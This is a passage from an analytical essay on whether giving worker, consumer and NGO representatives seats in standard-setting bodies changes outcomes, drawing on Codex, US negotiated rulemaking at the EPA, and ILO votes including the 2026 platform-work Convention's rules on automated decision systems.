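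To test the theory, Tallberg and colleagues approached a random sample of 900 NGOs involved in five organisations: the central bodies of the UN, the UN Environment Programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States. Between December 2011 and July 2012, 423 of the NGOs completed a questionnaire, rating their own influence from 1 to 10 and reporting how often they supplied information and how many opportunities they had to take part in policy-making. The researchers used regressions to compare the effects of information and access with those of staff numbers, alliances with other groups and efforts to mobilise public opinion.

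At the UN, an average NGO that very often supplied information would rate its influence about 2.3 points higher than one that supplied none. Going from no opportunities for access to many raised the predicted rating in all the organisations, by about 1.6 points at the UN, 3.3 at the UN Environment Programme and 3.6 in the three regional organisations. At the Environment Programme, supplying information seemed to help only because it led to more access. In the regional organisations, supplying information made no measurable difference, perhaps because NGOs there worked more on human rights and security, where governments guard their control closely.

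Neither a larger staff nor campaigns to mobilise the public brought a consistent advantage. A French diplomat told the researchers that a loud message was useless if it could not fit into the diplomatic process. An observer who expects a public outcry over a food standard may therefore have more influence by telling delegates about it than by organising a campaign.

These results depend on NGOs' ratings of their own access and influence. Optimistic respondents could rate both highly, creating a link even if access had no effect. Officials may also give more access to groups that are already influential. The researchers checked for exaggeration and found that NGOs that relied on membership fees, and so had a reason to boast, did not rate their influence significantly higher than others did. In 19 interviews, UN officials and diplomats also stressed information and contacts much more than money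 or campaigns.

The survey did not cover Codex and counted business associations as NGOs, so it can't show that consumer groups gain influence there. It is also weak evidence that money doesn't matter. About half of the NGOs that did not take part in the telephone survey said they lacked the resources, so the poorest groups may be missing from the results.

If the theory does apply to Codex, industry could have an advantage. The company that developed a drug will often have the most data about it, and so the most to offer in exchange for access. A consumer group may know more about what people eat or how they read a label, but it has to pay for any laboratory work itself.

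### Who can afford to attend

Codex does not pay observers' travel costs. A trade association with rich members can send people to every relevant committee, while a consumer group may have to choose between them. In 2003 Consumers International described consumer observers as "already stretched too thin" to keep up with Codex's growing agenda. It also cited a Codex secretariat report on training for officials in developing countries, which showed that food industry organisations had co-sponsored every workshop listed for Asia and several in Latin America. Consumers International, which had an interest in the conclusion, inferred that officials probably heard only one side of some disputes.

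Defenders of observer status can reply that money and better rules would solve these problems without giving anyone a vote. Codex already pays for Executive Committee members from developing countries to attend the committee's meetings, and it could do the same for public-interest observers. But governments may not want to fund groups that criticise them.

Online meetings would cost less. At the Commission's 2023 session, Patti Rundall of the International Baby Food Action Network, a public-interest observer, supported a mix of online and in-person attendance. She argued that it would help poorer countries, which cannot send as many people to meetings (Rundall, 2023, *IBFAN Comments made by Patti Rundall during CAC46*). The same reasoning applies to poorer observers.

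Codex also allows some committees to work entirely by correspondence. In these committees the chair treats silence as agreement, so a small group that has no time to answer every message may appear to consent to a text it hasn't read.

Codex has a few rules on conflicts of interest. Governments that appoint committee chairs may consider whether a candidate's activities could create a conflict with anything on the agenda, but they do not have to. Observers disclose their funding when they apply, and must report important changes later. The secretariat must tell the Commission whom each observer represents, but the rules on NGOs do not require it to report who funds them. Codex could require this, or ask speakers to declare who paid for the studies they cite. Delegates would then know how sceptical to be, but consumer groups would still have fewer studies of their own. A subsidy that covered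 research as well as travel would do more to close that gap.

In a 2004 survey, Consumers International tried to measure how well consumer groups could take part in Codex. Only 32 of 211 consumer organisations (15 per cent) answered, according to FoodNavigator's *Is Codex doing enough?*. Three-quarters of the respondents said they received Codex papers only a week before meetings, and 67 per cent got their documents from the Codex website. Consumers International concluded that industry lobbyists had more influence than consumer representatives on governments' domestic consultations before Codex meetings.

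Three-quarters of 32 is only 24 organisations, and the 179 that didn't answer may have had different experiences. Groups with a complaint had more reason to reply, while those with nobody to spare for Codex may not have replied. The survey could therefore make consumers' position look worse or better than it was.

It is also evidence about national governments more than about observer seats. Under Codex rules, committee chairs should send out papers at least two months before a session, and each country's Codex office is responsible for passing them on. If a consumer group received them a week before the meeting, its own government may have caused much of the delay. Raymond O'Rourke, a food lawyer, likewise questioned whether Codex was to blame for differences in money and tradition between national consultations. But observers need governments to take up their wording, and a delegation that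 has heard mostly from industry at home is less likely to take up a consumer group's.

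## The case that seats change little, or make standards worse

Paying for consumer groups' travel and research would narrow the gap with industry, but some sceptics doubt that any realistic subsidy could close it. Their argument goes back to the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would cost ten manufacturers $10 million each and save 50 million customers $4 each. The customers would gain $200 million, twice what the manufacturers would lose. But each manufacturer can justify hiring an engineer and a lawyer to fight the rule, while no customer will give up an afternoon for a $4 saving they would get anyway if others did the work. Olson concluded that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake are more likely to organise than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

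In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli asked who prevails in the private bodies that write international accounting rules and product standards. They argue that companies need expertise and money to win, but also early notice of proposals and a national body that can represent them abroad. European firms often did better than American ones on product standards because many competing organisations set standards in the United States. If a large American manufacturer can lose because it hears about a proposal late, a consumer group with a seat but no engineer has little chance of winning. Adding more seats may not help, since industry can fill them too. Trade bodies far outnumber consumer groups among Codex observers, and industry has a strong presence on the committees writing European AI standards.

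Other critics think seats can do harm by making a decision look shared when it was not. Sherry Arnstein made this argument about American urban renewal in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Officials would put a few residents on a board where the other members could outvote them, which Arnstein called "placation" and classed as tokenism. On this view, a standards body might settle a rule among company engineers and then cite a patient group on its committee as proof of wide support. The patient group would also find it harder to criticize a rule it had apparently helped to write.

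A third objection is that interest groups should have no say in the limit, because it is a technical question, like the load at which a climbing rope breaks. This goes further than Codex, which keeps these groups out of the scientific assessment but lets them argue about the limit. Even if climbers and manufacturers end up agreeing on the engineer's number, they may have spent a year reaching that agreement.

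### Negotiated rulemaking in the United States

US federal agencies have tried negotiated rulemaking, which bears on all of these objections. An agency normally drafts a rule itself, publishes it, invites written comments and then issues a final version, which people can challenge in court. In negotiated rulemaking, a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and agency staff first tries to agree on the draft.

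*Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) traces the idea of negotiated rulemaking to a 1979 essay by Schuck. Philip Harter, an expert on administrative law, turned it into a workable procedure in 1982, and Congress endorsed it in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. The Act suggests limiting committees to 25 members. Anyone who expects a rule to affect them significantly, and who thinks nobody on the committee will represent them, may apply for a place.

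*In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023) recounts that Harter's design required every participant's consent to any result, unless the participants agreed otherwise. An environmental group on such a committee can therefore block a consensus alone, which workers at the ILO cannot do, but the agency may still write a rule without the committee's agreement. Even when everyone agrees, the agency has to invite public comments and may change the text. The group's veto is most useful when the companies fear what the agency would do by itself.

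### Coglianese's count and Harter's reply

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Cary Coglianese (1997) tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus*. He found 67 negotiated rulemakings that agencies had announced by the end of 1996, of which 35 had produced final rules, 19 were pending and 13 had been abandoned. Negotiated rules made up only 0.07 per cent of all final federal rules since 1983. His main comparison used the 12 negotiated rules completed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which used the procedure most.

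| | Negotiated EPA rules | EPA rules used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time | 777 days | 872 days |
| Share challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant rules under two major statutes |

The times for comparison come from an earlier study of 150 of the EPA's more substantial rules. Negotiation seems to have saved about three months, but Coglianese counted from the EPA's announcement that it would form a committee, while the earlier study counted from the date a rule entered the agency's internal system. For four negotiated rules that appeared in both studies, Coglianese's method gave an average about four months shorter, so the choice of starting point could account for the entire apparent saving. Three more negotiated rules were still pending, and if the EPA had finished them all at the end of 1996, the average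 for negotiated rules would have risen to 1,129 days.

The slowest of the 12 was a rule to protect farmworkers from pesticides. One party left the talks, the committee never reached full consensus, and the EPA took nearly seven years to issue the rule.

Coglianese's figures on lawsuits surprised people more, because officials and scholars had long repeated that 80 per cent of EPA rules were challenged in court. He found no analysis behind that number. But 12 rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35 per cent chance of being challenged, six or more would be challenged about one time in five. The figures are better evidence against the claim that negotiation greatly reduces lawsuits. If it had halved that chance, six or more rules would be challenged only about one time in a hundred.

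Coglianese argues that the EPA probably chose less contentious rules for negotiation, because official guidance told agencies to choose rules that affected few parties and had a reasonable chance of consensus. The comparison would be unfair if the EPA had chosen its most contentious rules. Four of the 12 negotiated rules were "major", which usually means that they cost the economy over $100 million a year. That share is close to the one in the earlier study.

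Harter disputed the findings twice. He first replied in the same 1997 issue of the Duke Law Journal, calling them "meaningless". He argued that dates from the government's official journal could make negotiations look very long, because some agencies had published a proposal well before they turned to negotiation. Coglianese answered that he had measured from when an agency announced its plan to negotiate.

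Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, report that Harter's second reply accused Coglianese of using the wrong start and end dates and counting an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. Harter calculated that, with these errors corrected, negotiation cut the time the EPA took by about 32 per cent. He also said that none of the negotiated rules challenged in court matched what the committee had agreed, so the EPA's departures from the agreement, or something else in the rule, could have provoked the lawsuits.

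In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) maintained that none of these criticisms undercut his results. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that doubts remained about whether negotiation saved time or reduced litigation.

On lawsuits, the two men were partly measuring different things. Harter's point matters if the question is whether negotiators keep their word, but an agency that wants to stay out of court has failed once it is sued, whether or not they did. There is also at least one counterexample to Harter's claim, from talks on coatings for wooden furniture. Environmental groups feared that manufacturers would switch to other hazardous chemicals, so the committee agreed to list those chemicals as "of potential concern". Three chemical trade associations that were not on the committee then sued over the list.

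Neither man's figures support the sceptics who expect bargaining to slow standards down much. The estimates range from about 2 per cent slower, with the pending rules included, to 32 per cent faster. But negotiation required more concentrated work from the people involved, which small organisations may find harder to manage than a long wait.

### Could smaller groups keep up?

Langbein and a colleague, Neil Kerwin, interviewed more than 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations, and later compared negotiated with ordinary rulemaking. Their evidence gives some support to the argument about resources. When participants were asked what information they had needed, 64 per cent of environmental groups' answers concerned science or technology, compared with about a quarter of companies' answers. No environmental representative reported having all the necessary information from the start. Schuck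 and Kochevar cite a study by the same two researchers, which found that participants in negotiations also spent nearly twice as much, relative to the resources they had available, as participants in ordinary rulemaking.

But the poorer groups did not seem to lose influence by negotiating. Freeman and Langbein report that participants in both negotiated and ordinary rulemaking saw the EPA and big business as the most powerful. Participants were slightly more likely to think environmental groups had too much influence in negotiations than in ordinary rulemaking. A seat may also have helped these groups learn from their opponents, since participants named each other as a source of learning almost four times as often as they named the EPA. But when information was missing, the most common explanation was that somebody had it and would not share it.

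Defenders of seats can also point out that a group doesn't need to match an industry's budget to influence a standard. The environmental groups in the furniture talks only needed to know enough about coatings to foresee one way around the rule, and they got a list of chemicals into the text. The survey of NGOs by Tallberg and colleagues found no consistent advantage from having more staff, although it may have missed the poorest groups.

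Olson's theory applies less to workers than to consumers. Unions collect dues and can offer members benefits that non-members don't get, and in some workplaces people had to join. A union that is given a seat therefore already has staff and a steady income. A new consumer seat may need a budget before it is much use.

### More satisfied, but no more influential

People who took part in negotiations were more satisfied than those in ordinary rulemaking and more inclined to accept the outcome as legitimate, but the two groups had about the same influence on the agency. Freeman and Langbein see this as a good reason to negotiate more often. Someone who shares Arnstein's worry could read the same finding as proof that a seat makes people feel better about a decision they did not change.

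The evidence cannot settle which reading is right. It consists largely of participants' own impressions, and the EPA, which ran the negotiations, helped to fund the research. "About the same influence" also doesn't mean none, since two-thirds of the negotiators thought they had a major or moderate effect on the outcome. Participants in ordinary rulemaking in the US already have the right to comment and, often, to sue. In a private standards body that offered outsiders neither right, a seat could add more influence than it did at the EPA, or it could be an empty gesture that no court would review.

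The best reply to the charge of tokenism is that an organisation that wants legitimacy depends on others to grant it. A group can turn down a seat, as the Citizens Coal Council did in 1994 when a federal mining agency invited it to negotiate, or it can resign and publish its reasons. The more an organisation needs the group's participation, the more it should be willing to concede to keep it. But the group has this leverage only if it can leave without serious harm to itself. A group that depends on the organisation for funding, or that has signed a confidentiality agreement, may lend its name and get little in return.

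### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The legal scholar William Funk studied the EPA's negotiated limits on smoke from wood stoves. He concluded that the negotiators had used data as bargaining chips, and that the EPA then presented their compromises to the public as its own reasoned conclusions. In negotiated rulemaking, Funk wrote, "the facts don't matter as long as everyone is happy". Judge Richard Posner raised a related concern in a 1996 case about student loans, in which an official had promised to follow any consensus unless there were compelling reasons not to. Posner said this sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated".

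Schuck and Kochevar reply that negotiated rules still face public comment and court review, and that agencies also bargain with interest groups in ordinary rulemaking, though less openly. Schuck was defending his own idea, but Posner's case supports part of the reply, because the court held that the official's promise was not binding. The reply is much weaker for a private body whose standards no court reviews.

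A more fundamental reply is that experts cannot settle the whole question. Suppose toxicologists agree that, over a career, a solvent will kill eight in every 10,000 workers under a loose limit and one under a strict limit, and economists agree that the strict limit will cost $500 million. Their findings don't determine whether saving seven lives per 10,000 workers is worth that money. Somebody has to decide that, and the workers who breathe the solvent may decide differently from the shareholders who pay for the ventilation.

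A dispute over asbestos in schools shows how a value judgement can look like a technical one. After the EPA issued its negotiated rule in 1987, an asbestos industry association sued, complaining among other things that the agency had not defined a safe level of exposure. According to Coglianese, the association had signed the committee's limited agreement, and the court upheld the rule. Scientists can estimate the harm at each level of exposure, but calling a level safe also requires deciding how much harm to accept.

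This reply justifies giving outsiders a say over the threshold but not over the measurements, and it doesn't show that negotiation is a good way to choose the threshold. Under the guidance on negotiated rulemaking, agencies were to avoid issues on which a party would have to compromise a fundamental value, and Harter himself thought competing interests could not reach agreement on those. The EPA mostly used the procedure for what one of its reports called "second-tier" rules, which dealt with how to carry out a programme rather than what it should require. If everyone must consent, the questions on which outsiders have the strongest claim to be heard may be the ones a committee is least able to resolve. A majority vote, or an elected government that has heard all sides, can at least settle them.

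### The facts that divide the two sides

Much of the remaining disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

- Were the votes pivotal, in committee as well as at the end? If ILO standards would have passed with the same wording without workers' votes, then the votes were largely symbolic.
- Did observers change the text? Sceptics expect consumer groups at Codex to succeed only when governments or companies already wanted the same thing.
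- Did anyone use the stronger text? A union may win strict wording in a Convention that few countries ratify. If that happens often, seats could change documents without making anyone safer.
- Do seats work when a few firms hold most of the knowledge? In talks on leaks from chemical plants, an EPA official noticed that the companies were overlooking a problem with the rules for compressors, which they later got changed after going to court. The official could see the problem because people outside those companies also understood compressors. Far fewer outsiders can examine an AI model that its developer has not released.

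## Did workers' votes change ILO Conventions?

Workers' votes have rarely decided whether the ILO adopts a Convention. They have mattered more in the committees that choose a standard's legal form and wording, although the evidence on committee votes is less complete.

### What the voting figures show

If everyone votes in the final ballot and workers cast their quarter of the votes in favour, their votes can decide the result only when a Convention gets less than 75 per cent of the yes and no votes. Few Conventions have come close to that. In Boockmann's figures, about 90 per cent of votes from the 1960s to the 1980s were in favour. The share fell to 80 per cent in the 1990s, but only 5 per cent were against and the rest were abstentions, so support was still about 94 per cent of the yes and no votes.

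No Convention failed in a final vote between 1960 and 1997. Two Recommendations failed in the early 1960s because too few delegates voted yes or no. The Conference adopted one of them, on working hours, a year later. Workers' delegates later proposed counting recorded abstentions towards the quorum, which would make it harder to block a standard by abstaining. The Conference approved the change in 1986, but too few countries had ratified it for it to take effect when Boockmann wrote in 2000.

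Votes against Conventions came mainly from employers and mostly concerned working conditions other than health and safety. Boockmann traces the rise in opposition in the 1990s to two Conventions, on part-time work and on what workers can claim when their employer goes bankrupt. Employers may find it easier to vote against rights for part-time workers than against protection from carcinogens.

The committees disagreed more openly. Between 1960 and 1997, 125 committees worked on the 54 Conventions and 61 Recommendations that the Conference adopted outside the maritime sector. They held 3,026 votes, or about 24 per committee. Nine committees never voted, while one on hygiene in shops and offices voted 105 times in 1963.

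Only 121 of these were record votes, and even for those the ILO does not officially publish how committee members voted. A rough test of whether workers' votes were decisive is still possible. If everyone votes and workers cast their third of the votes in favour, any proposal that wins less than two-thirds would have lost its majority without their votes. Workers can therefore be decisive even when the result isn't close.

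Committees held about one fewer vote per sitting on health and safety than on other working conditions. Boockmann's estimate controls for the length of the discussion and whether it was the first or second, but his model explains only a small part of the variation. Employers and workers may agree more about safety, in which case workers' votes would add little. Or they may try harder to reach consensus because they want more countries to ratify the Convention, and employers may then be making concessions that don't appear in the voting record.

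### Two votes on whether a standard should be binding

In 1982 the Conference put vocational rehabilitation, which helps disabled people prepare for and find work, on the next year's agenda as a subject for a Recommendation. When the committee met in 1983, the workers' group proposed an amendment to make the text a Convention. The amendment failed on a show of hands, but the workers demanded a record vote and narrowly won it. The text became Convention 159.

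Boockmann does not explain why the second vote went differently. More members may have been present, or some governments may not have wanted to go on record against a binding text for disabled people. He notes that delegates sometimes request a record vote to pressure others whose position would be unpopular at home.

Workers almost certainly changed the outcome. They proposed the change, insisted on the second vote and held a third of the votes in a close contest. Codex observers could not have done the same. This is strong evidence that workers' votes changed a standard's legal force, though the standard was about employment rather than safety.

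Such a switch has required a two-thirds majority since 1987, so the workers' narrow majority would now fall short. This gives the Office, which writes the draft, more say over legal form than it had in 1983.

The committee on platform work voted on the same question in June 2025. It chose a Convention with a Recommendation by 1,480 votes to 1,064, according to *Is This a Giant Leap in the Making?* (2025) by CICOPA, an international organisation of co-operatives. These must be weighted committee votes, because the full Conference has no more than 748 votes.

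If all three groups voted in full, each had 848 votes. If every worker voted for a Convention and every employer against, their votes cancelled out, and governments must have voted 632 to 216 in favour to produce the margin of 416. The table shows what would have happened if other combinations of groups had voted in the same way.

| Who votes | For a Convention | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
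| Governments, employers and workers | 1,480 | 1,064 | Passes with 58% |
| Governments and employers | 632 | 1,064 | Fails with 37% |
| Governments and workers | 1,480 | 216 | Passes with 87% |
| Governments only | 632 | 216 | Passes with 75% |

The committee would have rejected a Convention if workers had been observers while employers kept their votes. If only governments had voted, they would still have chosen a Convention, so workers' votes were pivotal only because they cancelled out the employers' votes.

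The reported totals fit these assumptions if 106 governments had eight votes each and split 79 to 27. But absences and divided groups could produce the same totals, so this is only a plausible reconstruction.

The finding that workers were pivotal does not depend on how employers voted. If workers had a third of the votes and all voted yes, only 632 yes votes came from governments and employers combined. The finding about governments is less certain, because it would fail if about a quarter of employers had also voted yes. The International Domestic Workers Federation's *Our Struggle Pays Off* supports it, reporting that the workers' group and a majority of governments backed a Convention, but the federation took part in the committee and favoured that result.

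The Office's first proposal also mattered. It proposed both a Convention and a Recommendation, as the World Employment Confederation's *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026) notes. If the committee had been working from a draft Recommendation alone, 58 per cent would not have been enough to make the text binding under the 1987 rule.

### Limits on dangerous substances

The Benzene Convention of 1971 requires governments to cap benzene, a solvent that can cause leukaemia, at 25 parts per million or lower in workplace air. A numerical limit like this should be easier to trace than a phrase such as "appropriate measures".

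This was one of the few Conventions that the Conference adopted after a single discussion, so workers had only one committee in which to change it. The number matched the ceiling that a professional body, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, already recommended. The number therefore more likely came from specialists than from a bargain between unions and employers. Workers may have helped to get a number into the treaty at all, but the match isn't evidence that they did. The United States cut its legal limit to 1 part per million in 1987, while the Convention still has its original ceiling.

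An earlier Convention suggests that workers' votes could not guarantee a complete ban. The agenda of the 1921 Conference included prohibiting white lead, a poisonous pigment, in painting. The Convention it adopted bans white lead only inside buildings, exempts railway stations and industrial premises, and allows pigments with up to 2 per cent lead. However, a body without workers' votes might have adopted an even weaker text.

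Asbestos gave unions one of their clearest reasons to fight for strict wording. Convention 162 (1986) bans crocidolite (blue asbestos) and the spraying of asbestos. *ILO adopts asbestos standard; focuses on employment issues*, an account by Linsenmayer, a US Labor Department official, reports that the Convention leaves bans on other types to national governments. Countries that ratify it must also have exposure limits and inspections, but the Convention does not specify the limits.

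Unions may have won the two bans against opposition, failed to win a wider ban that included chrysotile (the white asbestos that made up most of the trade), or both. The text fits all three possibilities, so on its own it is weak evidence of what workers' votes achieved.

In 2006, after discussions in its safety and health committee, the Conference adopted a resolution calling for an end to future asbestos use. The resolution also stated that nobody should use Convention 162, a partial ban, to justify continued use. Defenders of chrysotile had been arguing against a complete ban on the grounds that the Convention endorsed "controlled use".

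The resolution is not binding and did not change the Convention's wording. Unions and many doctors were campaigning for a worldwide ban by then, and the European Union had banned nearly all remaining uses by 2005, so many governments had their own reasons to support the resolution. Workers' votes may have helped, but these events don't show that they were needed.

### The standard that employers stopped

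The contract labour standard, which the Conference abandoned in 1998, shows most clearly how employers can use their seats. It would have covered people who work for a company through a contractor or under a commercial contract but are not its employees. Employers argued that it would interfere with ordinary business contracts. Workers had a third of the committee's votes in both 1997 and 1998 but could not get a Convention to the final vote.

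The employers called their opposition "implacable", which may exaggerate their role, since governments also disagreed about whom the standard should cover. But the employers kept the text from reaching a final vote instead of just softening it, an unusual result that fits their account.

In 2006 the Conference returned to a narrower form of the subject and adopted Recommendation 198, on how to tell whether someone is an employee, despite the employers' opposition. Under the Recommendation, governments should look at how people actually work rather than at what their contract calls them. In 2026 Convention 193 became the first ILO Convention to make that principle binding, for platform work, according to De Stefano (2026) in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*.

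Workers also wanted Convention 193 to refer to Recommendation 198 by name, but the final text doesn't, according to the union-side article *Can the New ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* in Bot Populi. The employers' resistance in 1998 may have delayed a binding rule by 28 years, and that rule covers only the platform economy.

### What Convention 193 requires of automated systems

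Five articles of Convention 193 deal with the systems that platforms use to manage workers and their data. Governments that ratify it must put these rules into national law or practice:

- Article 13: Before people start work, platforms must tell them and their representatives that automated systems monitor or evaluate them or make decisions about their work. They must also explain how far these systems affect working conditions and access to work.
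- Article 14: Governments must ensure that platforms use automated systems responsibly and in line with fundamental labour rights, such as freedom from discrimination.
- Article 15: Workers may ask for a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work. They may also ask for a review, "as appropriate", if a decision costs them money they are owed, their account or their job.
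- Article 16: Platforms may process personal data only for the legitimate purpose for which they collected it and in ways compatible with the Convention. Workers may ask to see, correct or erase their data.
- Article 17: Platforms may not suspend or deactivate an account, or end someone's work, on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

These are mostly rights to information and a fair procedure. If a platform's fraud detector deactivates a driver's account, the driver can ask why and request a review, but Article 15 doesn't require the platform to restore the account during the review.

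The articles are also open to dispute about the review itself. Article 15 requires "appropriate human involvement", but doesn't state that a person must reconsider the decision. EEAS's *ILC114*, the European Union's closing statement to the committee, welcomed the clause as establishing human review, and De Stefano argues that a person must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision. But a platform could reply that an employee who supervises the automated review is involved enough.

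### Who gained between the drafts

Most of the text was still open after the first round of talks in June 2025. World Employment Confederation's *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025), an employers' account, estimates that the committee had covered about 15 per cent of it. The Office published new drafts in August 2025 and March 2026, according to Privacy International's *The ILO Convention on decent work in the platform economy*. Comparing the final Convention with these drafts and with negotiators' demands shows roughly who gained.

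Privacy International's *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention supplemented by a Recommendation* (2026) covers changes to the draft up to March 2026. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* compares earlier wording with the adopted text. Sangam Tripathy, who wrote it, advises an Indian federation of app-based transport workers.

| Subject | Earlier draft or proposal | Adopted text | Who gained |
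|---|---|---|---|
| Information about systems | A proposal in 2025 to give workers access to source code | Disclosure of the systems' use and effects, but no right to see the code | Both sides |
| Responsible use | A direct duty on platforms not to infringe labour rights | A duty on governments to ensure responsible use | Employers |
| Review of decisions | Human review, with a role for workers' representatives | "Appropriate human involvement", at the individual worker's request | Employers |
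| Personal data | A duty to limit the data collected, but no explicit right of access | A right to request access, correction and erasure, but no explicit limit on the amount collected | Both sides |
| Deactivation | A ban on "unjustified" grounds | A ban on "unlawful" grounds | Employers |

The change from "unjustified" to "unlawful" could matter a great deal, because in some countries a platform that deactivates a courier for no good reason may not have broken any law. De Stefano replies that unlawful grounds can include arbitrary decisions that breach a duty of good faith. Some courts may accept that reading, but workers would not have had to argue for it under the earlier wording. Tripathy still counts the article as a win for workers, so even a sceptical observer's tally can miss a weakened clause.

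Employers gained on source code partly because the workers' side had asked for so much. According to Bot Populi, the workers' proposal made American employers so angry that they urged the US government to stay in the ILO to oppose it. Workers still got a duty to disclose automated systems, but the final Convention also requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, which could limit what the disclosures contain.

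The Office made some of the most important changes before the final talks began. In March 2026 it moved several specific protections from the draft Convention to the accompanying Recommendation. These included rules on long working hours, on safety training, equipment and protective clothing, and on discrimination and harm to health from automated systems. The Office had received comments from governments, employers and workers, so attributing the change to one group would require tracing those comments.

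Moving these detailed protections to the Recommendation meant they would not be legally binding. Because the Recommendation was left unfinished in June, they have no status for now, even as non-binding guidance. Anyone who accepted the move in March as a compromise has not received the guidance they expected in exchange. Tripathy expects the ILO to return to the Recommendation in the next two or three years.

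Workers did keep or gain some safety protections. The Convention gives all platform workers, including self-employed ones, a right to leave work they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger, without suffering "undue consequences". A courier should be able to stop riding in a storm without an algorithm cutting off later orders. According to Tripathy, labour groups and governments together also kept protection against harassment by customers in the text, although employers argued that platforms couldn't control how customers behaved.

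### The deal behind closed doors

The best evidence that seats affected the wording is how negotiators wrote the hardest clauses. De Stefano reports that the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated Articles 14, 15 and 17 in private, with the committee's chair present. They negotiated the article on which country's law applies and the paragraph on minimum pay for workers who are not employees in the same way. Governments had fewer chances than usual to put their views on record.

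De Stefano advised the workers' group during the negotiations and had earlier written a model Convention at the ITUC's request. He was in a good position to know about the talks, though he is not a neutral judge of the result. His account still supports the limited conclusion that workers' representatives negotiated these clauses directly with employers, rather than just commenting on them. NGO observers had no right to enter the room where these negotiations took place.

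All five provisions ended up weaker than in earlier drafts, according to comparisons by Privacy International and Tripathy. For example, the March draft required governments to extend minimum pay protection to self-employed workers "to the extent possible and as appropriate", while the Convention only requires governments to consider it. Earlier wording also applied the law of the country where people work, but under the Convention that law only "preferably" applies.

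This doesn't show that workers would have done better without a seat at the talks. Negotiators probably moved the most disputed clauses to private talks because they could not settle them in open committee, and those clauses were the most likely to need concessions. Some clauses discussed openly also became weaker. One required employment status to be judged "primarily" by the facts. Employers got "primarily" changed to "mainly" and added the words "among other elements". De Stefano thinks these words leave room for countries to presume that platform workers are employees, while Tripathy thinks platforms will use them to avoid employing anyone.

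The drafts also don't reliably show what governments would have written alone, because unions had already influenced them through the questionnaire and later comments. Even if workers made concessions from the draft, the final text could still be better for them than one they had no part in. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that the European Union's Platform Work Directive already contained rules on explaining automated decisions and on human oversight. European governments might therefore have asked for similar clauses even if unions had not.

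A model Convention that the ITUC commissioned from De Stefano helps to show the limits of workers' influence. It provided for information, explanation and review, as well as bargaining over automated systems and assessments of their impact. The adopted articles on automated systems include the first three but contain no express duty to bargain or assess impact. The ITUC did not necessarily endorse every clause, so the model is only an approximate list of what unions wanted.

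NGOs without votes asked for some of the same things. Privacy International and its allies wanted a public register of automated systems, independent audits and a right for workers to see their personal data. Only the last of these made it into the Convention, and it can't be clearly credited to the NGOs, because unions and many governments also wanted stronger data protection. There is no evidence here that observers achieved on their own what the workers' group could not.

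### Why most employers accepted the result

The final vote looks very different from the committee vote a year earlier. Only eight delegates voted against Convention 193, and workers' votes did not decide the outcome. If the US and New Zealand governments each cast both their votes against it, at most four employers did too. Bot Populi reports that most employers voted in favour.

The United States objected to having a detailed binding treaty at all. Its representative, Lorenzo Riboni, told delegates that "overly rigid rules hinder innovation" and hurt the workers they were supposed to help, according to the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin. Employers had made a similar argument in 2025, saying that the ILO should guide national laws rather than write them. After losing the vote on a binding text, they welcomed the decision to base it on general principles.

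Employers may have supported the final Convention because it had become flexible enough, or because they decided that voting against it would look bad and change nothing. Either way, workers' votes in 2025 probably had an effect, because they left employers negotiating over a Convention rather than a Recommendation. Employers then used the second round to reduce what the binding text required. The evidence is strong that the committee vote changed the standard's legal force, but only moderate that workers' seats changed its content, because we know who negotiated the main clauses but not what governments would have adopted if workers had not had seats.

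Participants' own assessments don't show who did better. IndustriALL, a global union federation, said the Conference had delivered "real, concrete wins for workers". The World Employment Confederation, which represents staffing agencies, was "reasonably satisfied", though it failed to get a ban on charging fees to jobseekers. Staffing agencies often employ people themselves and may gain if platforms have to employ their workers too, so the agencies' satisfaction is weak evidence of how the platforms felt.

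Tripathy's article-by-article assessment gives workers eight wins, nine losses and four mixed results. As a labour activist, he has little reason to understate a union victory, which makes the losses more credible. But he also speaks for app-based workers' groups, which were competing with larger unions for recognition. He complains that the Convention requires governments to consult only "the most representative organizations of employers and workers" when they put it into practice, so newer groups that organise drivers and domestic workers directly are not guaranteed a place. The large unions and employers' federations that already have votes at the ILO are the most likely to qualify.

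## Did consumer and health observers change Codex standards?

Consumer groups at Codex have been on the winning side when governments stopped a standard, but there is little evidence that they got their own wording into one. In the disputes with the clearest records, they won only when the European Union (EU) was on their side, and sometimes lost even then.

Codex observers cannot vote, so evidence of their influence has to come from what they asked for, which governments agreed and what happened to the text. Governments' roll-call votes also show which countries changed sides and whether the consumer groups' biggest ally had enough votes to decide the result.

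### Growth hormones in beef

In July 1991 the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered residue limits for four hormones that make cattle grow faster. The Netherlands, speaking for the European Economic Community (EEC), the EU's forerunner, opposed any limit in principle because EEC countries banned the use of these hormones to promote growth. It did not object to the experts' safety assessment. The observer from the International Organization of Consumer Unions, later renamed Consumers International, supported the EEC. COMISA, an animal-drug industry federation, supported the limits. According to the report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission (1991), members rejected the limits by 27 votes to 12, with nine abstentions.

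Four years later the Commission voted on limits for five growth hormones. The EU wanted to wait for a scientific conference it was organising, but lost the vote on waiting by 31 to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot on the limits themselves, and members adopted them by 33 to 29, as the Codex Alimentarius Commission's 1995 report records.

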